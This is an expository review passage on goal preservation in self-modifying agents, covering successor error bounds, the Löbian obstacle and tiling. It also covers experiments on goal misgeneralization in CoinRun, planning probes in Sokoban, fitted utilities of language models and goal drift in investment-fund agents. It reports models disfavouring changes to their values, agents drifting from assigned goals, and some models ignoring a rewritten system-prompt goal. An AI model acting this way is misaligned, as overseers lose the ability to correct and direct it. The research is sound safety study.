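One of the four agents in the paper chooses imperfectly, so its action may be worth up to *ε* less than the best one. The other three choose perfectly but have flawed knowledge. One has utilities that are off by up to *ε* at each step, one has beliefs that are off by up to *ε*, and one discounts the future too heavily. For each agent, Tětek and colleagues calculate how much of the utility still available at a later step the agent could lose.

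For the agent that chooses imperfectly, the expected loss at step *t* is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If *γ* is 0.9, an agent can obtain at most 10. An agent that starts within 0.1 of the best could be losing 0.29 by step 11 and all 10 by step 45. The limits for the other agents are the same at every step.

| Flaw | Size of the flaw | Most the agent can lose from a later step onwards |
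|---|---|---|
| Choice of actions | Up to 0.1 below the best at the start | 0.29 at step 11, 1.02 at step 23, all 10 from step 45 |
| Utilities | Off by up to 0.01 | 0.2 out of 10 at any step |
| Beliefs | Off by up to 0.01 | 1.83 out of 10 at any step |
| Discounting | 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 out of 100 at any step |

A constant limit can still be large. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers seven steps of full utility followed by none over seven steps of no utility followed by full utility forever. With the correct discount factor of 0.99, the first future is worth about 7 and the second about 93.

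### Why only errors of choice grow

Suppose the robot gets a utility of 1 on each day it takes the road and 0 on each day it drives over the bridge. Its first program takes the road and installs a second program, which takes the road and installs a third, and so on. From the 45th onwards, every program drives over the bridge. Judged from day 1, losing all utility from day 45 onwards lowers the discounted total by only 0.9<sup>44</sup> × 10, or about 0.097, so the first program is within 0.1 of the best possible total. Judged from day 23, the 23rd program falls 0.98 short of the best, and the 45th program's total is 0. The original utility function could remain unchanged in memory the whole time.

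Each handover relaxes the standard by a factor of 1/*γ*. If *γ* is 0.9, a program that may lose 0.1 can act correctly today and defer the whole loss until tomorrow, when it amounts to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Tomorrow's program can do the same with its larger allowance.

An agent with slightly wrong utilities cannot drift like this. It chooses perfectly by the utilities it has, so it rejects any successor that would do worse by them, however small or distant the difference. In the worst case, it overrates a bad action by *ε* and underrates a good one by *ε* at every step, so it loses 2*ε* of utility per step and 2*ε*/(1 - *γ*) in total. This bound is the same on day 45 as on day 1. The same reasoning applies to agents that have slightly wrong beliefs or discount the future too heavily.

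### How much the bound shows

Whether the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts. If later days matter less to the designers, the robot in the example has lost only 0.097, and Tětek and colleagues agree that this is no cause for concern. They are concerned about designers who want good performance every day and discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. For a task with a fixed end and no discounting, the same argument limits the expected loss to *ε* at every step. But when the task is long, it is much harder for the agent to start out within 0.1 of the best over the whole task.

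An agent can also decline in this way without modifying itself. A program that takes the road for 44 days and then drives over the bridge is within 0.1 of the best on day 1, and it never changes itself. The paper's comparison works only if the agent without self-modification has to stay within *ε* of the best after every history. The paper's definition of such an agent includes this requirement informally, but its theorem combining all four flaws requires accuracy only at the start. Read literally, the theorem's claim about agents that cannot modify themselves is false, because the 44-day program is a counterexample.

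Some other details need correcting, but they don't change the main conclusion. The proof for inaccurate beliefs drops a factor of 1/*γ* between two lines. For the case in the table, the printed formula gives a maximum loss of 1.65, but the paper's worst-case example has a loss of 1.69. Restoring the factor raises the maximum to 1.83, the figure in the table. The simplified formula for impatient agents seems to lack a minus sign, since it gives a loss of 114 when the largest possible loss is 100.

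The limit for imperfect choice is an average over what the agent might observe. The paper's example of this swaps its two observations by mistake. In the corrected version, a rare first observation has a probability of 0.01. A successor that works perfectly in every other case, but gets nothing for ever after the rare observation, lowers the first program's expected utility by only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. The first program can therefore install it and still be within 0.1 of the best, even though everything is lost by step 2 if the rare observation comes.

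Tětek and colleagues also claim that Theorem 16, the guarantee for perfect agents, holds only with probability one and that an exception is easy to find, but this correction appears to be mistaken. Both papers assume that the agent gives every percept a probability above zero. Since there are finitely many percepts, every sequence of them up to a given step has a positive probability, so a result that holds with probability one holds for all of these sequences.

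The bounds describe the worst case for an agent that can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that typical agents would decline so fast. They add that an agent might gain little from knowing about its own errors, because the same errors could affect its reasoning about them.

The decline would stop if every new program had to meet the first program's standard after every history. To enforce this, an agent would have to judge how well its successor reasons.

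### Why an identical successor is hard to trust

Suppose the robot builds a successor with an identical utility function. The robot cannot check the successor by working out every choice it will make, because the successor will know things the robot does not. If the robot could predict every choice, it would have little need for a successor. So the robot has to base its trust on general facts about the successor, such as how it reasons.

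It also has to be very sure that each handover preserves the goal. If each of a million handovers has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. This is one reason researchers looked for a proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, found difficulties even in the simplest case. According to the reference entry *tiling agents*, an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself that go on to do the same, like a pattern repeating across a floor. In the entry's account, for agents that reason by logic, trusting later versions means proving that whatever those versions conclude will be true.

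Suppose the robot takes a route only after proving that it is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called *T*. The successor follows the same rule with the same *T*. The robot would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take a route only if *T* proves that the route is safe.
2. If *T* proves that a route is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore any route that the successor takes is safe.

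The robot can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. It must prove line 2 within *T*, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this, even though the robot already relies on *T* for everything it does. The theorem applies to any system that can do basic arithmetic and can therefore describe its own proofs. For any statement *S*, such a system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*" only if it can already prove *S*.

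To see why, let *S* be the false statement "the broken bridge is safe", and suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*". Löb's argument uses a sentence *C* that refers to itself, namely "if *T* proves *C*, then *S*".

1. Imagine that *T* proves *C*. Then *T* proves that if *T* proves *C*, then *S*.
2. *T* can check its own proofs, so it also proves that *T* proves *C*. From these two results, *T* proves *S*.
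3. *T* can carry out the reasoning in steps 1 and 2 itself. So *T* really does prove that if *T* proves *C*, then *T* proves *S*.
4. By our starting assumption, *T* proves that if *T* proves *S*, then *S*. Joining this to step 3, *T* proves that if *T* proves *C*, then *S*.
5. That last sentence is *C*, so *T* has proved *C*. By steps 1 and 2, it also proves *S*.

The robot has now "proved" that the broken bridge is safe. If it trusted *T* about every statement, it could prove every statement, including contradictions. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The robot can establish line 2 only for routes it has already proved safe, and for those it doesn't need to trust the successor's reasoning.

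The successor may still be exactly as reliable as the robot, and the same obstacle arises when the robot considers its own future self. An agent that insisted on this kind of proof would have to reject successors as good as itself. If it dropped that requirement, it would go ahead without the guarantee.

One way to avoid this problem is to give the robot a stronger system than its successor. If we add to *T* the assumption that whatever *T* proves is true, the enlarged system can prove line 2 about a successor that uses plain *T*. But each generation then has to reason with a weaker system than the one before. A robot that starts with ten layers of such assumptions can begin a chain of ten successors, but the last one uses plain *T* and cannot approve another like itself. The utility function might pass down the whole chain intact even though each successor can prove less than the one before.

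### Trust between agents that reason with probabilities

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't need a proof that its successor is safe. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors, but Demski and colleagues give some first results, which they call mathematical sketches.

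They define one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The definition always refers to a particular set of possible modifications. People can also trust an AI, if they would have no reason to wish its decisions were different. An AI trusts people if it has no wish to interfere when they modify it or shut it down.

Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. A utility function is unlikely to tile on its own. The argument that tomorrow's robot will serve today's utilities also relies on tomorrow's beliefs and decision rule, and on what the robot knows about that rule. If any of these can change, the argument may fail at the next handover. They therefore ask whether the whole design persists. The hardware can change as long as it still runs the software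 faithfully.

#### Why the results use updateless agents

Two versions of an agent can share a utility function and still disagree about what to do, because one has seen something the other has not. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

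Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 - 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates its beliefs refuses. Before the toss, that agent would therefore want to modify its later self to pay. An updateless agent evaluates the choice with the probabilities it had at the start, so it pays and has no reason to modify its later self.

Updatelessness also removes some of the reasons Miller and colleagues gave for an AI to change its utility function. An updateless AI would reward Alice for being nice without first making itself hate broken promises, because rewarding her was the better policy from the start. Alice would still need a way to tell that the AI was updateless.

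#### Choosing everything at once

UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, picks the best complete policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. Their only condition is fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it.

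The proof compares two policies. In one, the robot rewires itself with a soldering iron so that it will take the road tomorrow. In the other, it pretends to solder and takes the road tomorrow anyway. The two policies look the same from outside, so the fairness condition implies that they have the same expected utility. This condition excludes some of the hardest cases, such as the villain with the brain scanner.

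Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result because the agent settles all its future choices in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self's reasoning. No powerful agent could plan its whole future this way.

#### Trusting a later calculation

The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately when the situation arises, still using the probabilities it had at the start. It can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $3.50 on average and pressing green only $3, so it presses red. Such an agent could gain by turning itself into one that plans both choices together.

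Demski and colleagues first prove that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer to modify itself if it faces no such coordination problems. They admit that this proof assumes most of what they wanted to explain. In a further theorem, they use narrower assumptions and have the agent reason about its own decision rule.

Suppose the robot could solder its circuits tonight so that it will take the road tomorrow if it receives a report of cracks. By a finer version of the fairness condition, soldering is worth as much as pretending to solder would be if tomorrow's robot took the road anyway. Soldering therefore cannot be worth more than the best combination of an action tonight and a response to the report tomorrow.

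The robot also expects that leaving the response to tomorrow's calculation will work at least as well as fixing the best response now, an assumption Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax. They also assume that the response tomorrow's robot would choose separately is part of the best combination, and that the robot knows which decision rule it will use tomorrow. The robot therefore concludes, without knowing what it will do tomorrow, that soldering has no advantage over the best ordinary action tonight.

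The theorem shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to change itself. Like Hibbard's agent without his rule about ties, it might still make a change it considers equally good. The theorem also assumes that each modification alters just one response and does not force further modifications. This excludes the chain of programs that Tětek and colleagues describe, in which errors grow. Demski and colleagues hope to relax this restriction, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it cannot fully learn whether the change was good.

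The faith assumption is also very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An agent that chooses imperfectly cannot safely assume its later calculation will reach the best value. The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities. The known framework for doing this consistently requires more computation than any real machine could perform.

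#### Agents that have not finished thinking

A real agent is uncertain about the results of calculations it has not had time to do. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to such results, can produce early beliefs that are almost arbitrary. An updateless agent judges everything by its early beliefs. This stops it from disagreeing with its later self, but may also tie it to those early beliefs, however arbitrary they are.

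Demski and colleagues look for a solution in another version of the coin puzzle. The coin is biased by an unknown amount, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor takes those tosses into account when it works out what the agent would have done, an updateless agent should use them too. It should refuse to pay if the chance of heads is above 10/11. At 95 per cent, for example, paying is worth 0.05 × 100 - 0.95 × 10 = -$4.50. If the predictor instead averages over every series of tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what the tosses show. So an updateless agent can use new information when that was the best plan from the start. Demski and colleagues would like it to treat the results of further thinking in the same way, but say it is not yet clear how.

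*Seeking Collaborators*, a post about the same research programme, reports a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up on a personal website, claims to weaken the faith assumption by allowing a gap between what the agent expects from its later calculation and the best value. It also claims that the average gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Even if the proof is correct, a long-run average of zero allows occasional large mistakes, and one of those could be a bad choice of successor.

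### Keeping the ability to learn

The result that errors of belief do not grow assumes that these errors stay within *ε* throughout the agent's future. An agent that rewrites how it learns may break this assumption. Wang and colleagues study that possibility in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, which they first circulated as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. The version they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 contains proofs but no experiments.

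Their main theorem concerns the capacity of the models that an agent can reach by editing itself. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. Suppose the robot predicts that a bridge will fail if the load exceeds some threshold. It can choose a threshold that gives a single load either label, but no threshold labels the lighter of two loads dangerous and the heavier one safe, so the capacity is 1. A family with a capacity of 1,000 can perfectly fit some set of 1,000 bridge records, whichever of those bridges failed, so a perfect fit to those records is no evidence about the next bridge.

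Wang and colleagues call a family of models learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough, with high probability, for nearly the best possible predictions, whatever source the data come from. They prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all models it can reach has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. If each version of the robot contains a single fixed list of safe bridges, each has a capacity of zero, but if its edits can lead to any list, the versions together can fit anything.

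Whether an agent would cross this line is a separate question. The theorem in which capacity grows without limit assumes a utility function that gives a bonus for capacity itself, which is an odd thing to reward. An agent that cared only about fitting its records would have no reason to add capacity once it fitted them perfectly, at least until new records arrived. Wang and colleagues reply that the danger does not depend on the bonus, because any agent free to add capacity can cross the line unless something stops it.

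Their agent is also short-sighted, since it accepts any edit it can prove will raise its utility immediately. A realistic agent would consider the utility it would later lose by learning badly, and might refuse the edit. Learning can also still succeed without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often predict well despite a capacity that is far too large by the standards of worst-case theory.

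Reducing an AI's memory can do as much damage as increasing its capacity. Suppose the robot moves to a cheaper computer with a fixed number of internal states. Its utility function could be copied exactly, but the robot could store only as many load thresholds as the computer has states, so it would confuse some of the others no matter how many records it saw. Wang and colleagues use thresholds of this kind to prove that moving to a machine with fixed memory can make a learnable problem unlearnable.

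One proposed safeguard applies two tests to every edit. The new model must belong to a family whose capacity was limited in advance, and it must reduce the error on separate validation data by a large enough margin. For example, suppose measured error rates can be off by 0.02 and each edit must reduce the true error by at least 0.01. The measured error then has to fall by at least 0.05, because both the old and the new measurement could be off. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best model in the family has an error of 0.10, the agent can make at most 20 edits.

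The tests work only as long as they stay in force, and an agent may be able to raise its utility by loosening them. Designers could make the tests impossible to edit, enforce them from outside, or add another test for changes to them. That extra test would need protection too, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress. In their later paper on agentic safety, they point out that human feedback works only if the agent can learn from it, so people may be unable to repair an agent that has lost the ability to learn.

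### What each side can claim

Those who expect advanced AI to protect its goals can accept all these results. Omohundro's argument concerned what an agent would have reason to do, and an agent that foresaw any of these failures would usually have reason to prevent it. The Löbian obstacle limits what can be proved, but people and machines routinely act without proof. Demski and colleagues also show that, under idealised conditions, an agent can rely on a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

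Sceptics can reply that an agent may try to protect its goals and fail. None of these theorems covers an agent that combines imperfect choices, limited time to think and the ability to change how it learns. Keeping a stored utility function unchanged is also much easier than checking whether a successor will reason well in situations that nobody has foreseen. An agent with limited abilities might therefore preserve the function while the reasoning that connects it to action gets worse. Finding the function intact in such an agent would not settle the dispute, because both sides would expect it.

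## Tests of whether a represented goal controls a trained system

The views also differ on whether anyone can find out what steers a system by examining its internals. An engineer who inspects the bridge robot's code finds a labelled utility function, and can change one number in it and see what happens to the route. A neural network consists of thousands to billions of numbers, called parameters, that a training algorithm has adjusted until the network's outputs scored well. No programmer decided which parameters, if any, should hold a goal, so none of them is labelled as one.

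### The objective that shaped the network

A network's training objective is distinct from any goal of its own. Like the reward functions described earlier, the code that computes the objective is disconnected once training ends, unless the model keeps training while people use it. In an online discussion, *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, one participant confused the two, arguing that a large language model, a network that learns to continue text, has a utility function because a line of its training code scores how well it predicts the next piece of text. Another comment points out that changing an AI's utility function can make it safe only if the function is a distinct component that engineers can access. Researchers who want to know what a deployed network pursues therefore have to study the network itself.

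### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, but the researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran skilfully through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

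Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right often bumps into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

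More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels helped greatly. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. But designers can vary a feature only if they have thought of it. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

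Langosco and colleagues also wanted a way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. They compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid: that it was heading for a particular square, or that it was following an arbitrary policy with no goal. When the agent went to the place where its target used to be, the goal-directed explanation had a probability of 0.9999. When the agent got stuck because its starting point had moved, that probability was only 0.07. The method needs too much computation for large environments. It also uses only behaviour, so it is subject to the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

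The same CoinRun agent has two parts that are trained together. The "actor" chooses the moves, and the "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses that estimate to judge the moves. The critic is the nearest thing in this network to a stored utility function. On 950 images from the game, its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether the coin was present made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and went through and kept going right every time.

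The critic is disconnected after training because the program takes its moves from the actor alone, so changing the critic's estimate would not change any move. Someone who inspected the critic to learn the agent's goal would have wrongly concluded that it was the wall. These experiments leave open whether the actor represents "the right-hand end" as a goal or simply has a habit of running right.

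### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers have two main ways to look inside a network, and both use its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether a coin is on the screen. An intervention changes the activations while the network is running and checks whether its behaviour changes. A successful probe shows that the network represents the fact, but researchers need an intervention to show that the representation steers the network.

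A probe can accurately read information that has no effect on a system's behaviour. For example, the bridge robot writes the utilities 0 and 4 to a log and then runs the line "go fast", and a probe would read those utilities with perfect accuracy. Networks can contain similar by-products, because computing one thing often makes another easy to read. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from information about the input, so careful researchers compare it with a probe that is given only the input.

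Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found that steering vectors from a language model contained both information the model used and information it did not. Steering vectors are lists of numbers extracted from a model that change its output when researchers add them to its activations. These vectors encoded verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, such as "gave the boy a book" over "gave a book to the boy". Editing the verb bias in the vectors shifted which structures the model then preferred. The vectors also encoded error signals that could have driven the model's learning from examples in its input. A probe would have detected these signals as well as the verb bias, but the model did not use them when it produced text.

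Interventions can mislead as well. A large enough change may disrupt the network in a way that looks like the predicted effect. Researchers usually check for this by making a random change of the same size. An edit might also act through a pathway that is normally inactive. A successful edit therefore shows that a representation can control behaviour, but further evidence is needed to show that it ordinarily does.

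### A plan inside a Sokoban player

The clearest positive case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight walled grid. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that played as if it planned ahead, although its designers had given it no component for simulating the game. They wanted to know whether it really did plan.

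The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of facts about single squares. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". Each probe read only the 32 activations for its square and had just 160 parameters, so it could compute little by itself. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations. Their predictions for all the squares together formed mostly connected routes from the boxes to the targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before it began, the plans they read out became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to search.

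The intervention wrote a different plan into the network. A probe of this kind has a list of weights *w*<sub>k</sub> for each possible answer *k*. To make the network represent that answer at a square, Bush and colleagues added the weights to the activations *g* for the square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers made 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long path for pushing a box to its target. Without edits, the network took the short path. The researchers wrote "never" onto squares along that path and a direction onto the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long path.

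| Layer edited | Player's path, probe's weights | Player's path, random weights | Box's path, probe's weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked more often than one might expect, and their results varied widely. For the player's path at the third layer, the success rates of the five sets of random weights had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have diverted the player in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short path can make the network avoid it. The best evidence therefore comes from the box's path at the third layer, where the probe's weights worked four times in five and random weights almost never worked.

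This study shows a representation that steers behaviour, rather than a disconnected or redirected function, since changing the plan changed the moves as expected from the plan's content. But a plan is a means to a goal, and the edited network still put every box on a target. Nobody located or changed whatever makes it plan for that result. The goal might have its own representation, or it might exist only in the procedure that builds the plans. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a second game and in a second type of network, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

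### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

Researchers can also look for a utility function in a language model by asking it what it prefers. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

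The answers varied from one attempt to the next, so the researchers fitted a model in which each outcome's utility is itself variable, with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, a model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

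The fit improved as models grew larger. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples. Their preferences between gambles also came closer to expected utility. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had reversed. This resembles Omohundro's book-lover, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

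Linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations, again more accurately in larger models. The researchers conclude that the models contain representations of utility, but as in CoinRun, this leaves open whether the representations control anything. To test whether the models act on their utilities, the researchers asked them open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities extend beyond the A-or-B format, but a model that names a painting is still only stating a preference, and it gives up nothing by doing so.

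The format of the questions also affects the result. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which a model expresses about general principles, and revealed preferences, which show in its choices in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the measured agreement between the two depends on whether a model may decline to choose. Allowing neutral answers to the general questions removed weak preferences and raised the agreement substantially. When neutral answers were also allowed in the concrete situations, many models chose "depends" or "equal" so often that the agreement fell to about zero or below. A forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a stricter method, requiring a model to do whichever of two tasks it picks.

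### Whether the utilities affect the work

A preference can decide what a model picks without affecting how hard it works for the result. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities for outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each model received two versions of the same task, one promising an outcome it ranked high and the other an outcome it ranked low. Three other language models judged the results without seeing the promises.

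| First prompt | Second prompt | Pairs in which judges preferred the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

The promised outcomes had no reliable effect for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them. This shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than no promise. The interval does not rule out an average effect of three or four percentage points.

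These utilities are connected to the models' choices but seem unconnected to the quality of their work. However, Zhou and Ackerman did not edit any utility inside a model, and there is another possible explanation. A model might value an outcome but assign almost no probability to the sponsor in a prompt really paying for it. The utility would then have little influence on the model's effort, because it would be multiplied by a probability near zero. The models did write worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. But training to avoid harmful requests could make a model react to the harmful wording, regardless of how likely it considers the outcome.

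Other results suggest that preferences influence some kinds of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, an earlier study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist at a task that earns a donation depends on who will receive it. Persistence and performance are different measures, so both findings could be right. The findings rule out the broad claim that a model's preferences never affect its work. Zhou and Ackerman make a narrower claim and acknowledge that they did not test the most advanced models.

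Two other papers try to separate preferences from the rest of a model's decision-making. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) examines whether an instruction changes a model's beliefs or the weight it gives to different mistakes. The method estimates both from the model's answers, recalculates the decisions with one of them changed, and checks whether the result predicts the model's new decisions. In principle, this could distinguish a model whose utilities have changed from one that acts differently because its beliefs have changed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with errors such as occasional random choices. Both methods have to assume a form for the decision rule, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimated preferences would include part of the rule.

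### Interventions on language models

Few studies have changed a preference inside a language model and then watched its choices. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar. It finds a direction in the activations that encodes the incentive in two-action games, and pushes the activations along it. This shifted the models' preferences between the actions, but only "weakly and selectively". In two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the effect was strongest in games where the incentive alone determined the preferred action, and random pushes of the same size did almost nothing. This is evidence that the represented incentive has some control. The weak effect may understate that control, because some models already favoured one action so strongly that a push could hardly increase the preference.

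Researchers can also intervene on the text that a model writes while it reasons. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes cutting this text at various points and inserting a sentence. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6 per cent of cases, but a sentence that supported the leading action raised that action's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. The written reasoning therefore influences the decision, though less once the model strongly prefers an action. Neither study shows a disconnected or redirected utility function.

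### Goals that stay in the instructions

A language model agent's goal is usually written in a system prompt that stays at the start of everything it reads, so researchers can easily find the goal and check whether the agent still follows it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told four models to manage a simulated investment fund for either the highest profit or the lowest carbon emissions. The stocks that served one goal did not serve the other. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent towards the other goal without telling it to change.

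The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the drift was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift.

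In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, and then switch. Drift returned, even with the forceful prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. The agents were worse at selling the stocks they already held than at stopping further purchases.

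Arike and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, drift mostly fell, so the amount of text after the goal was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random characters, drift rose with the number of such responses. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

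Making the instruction more forceful changed what the agents did in these runs, so it was not disconnected. It is better described as a redirected function, because the goal still had some influence but other text in the input led the agents to act against it. However, when the researchers asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, GPT-4o mini usually named one close to the competing goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. An agent that reports a different goal may have replaced the old one, in which case the system prompt no longer records its goal.

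*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, up to GPT-5.1 from late 2025. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when other models took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, several that had resisted the pressure continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Some of the others seemed to identify the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. For example, after a long phase under a temporary goal, they put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones. The models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they put hospital patients in order, so the effect depends on the task.

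In another experiment, the researchers had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, although the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched.

Of the experiments on language models here, this one comes closest to showing a disconnected function, because the stored goal changed and the behaviour did not. The test is confounded, because the emails and articles changed along with the goal and now pressed the agent to keep seeking profit. The function also wasn't disconnected from the start, since both models had followed the system prompt for 30 steps under pressure alone. The record of their own earlier actions, perhaps together with the new pressure, therefore kept the rewritten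 goal from changing their behaviour.
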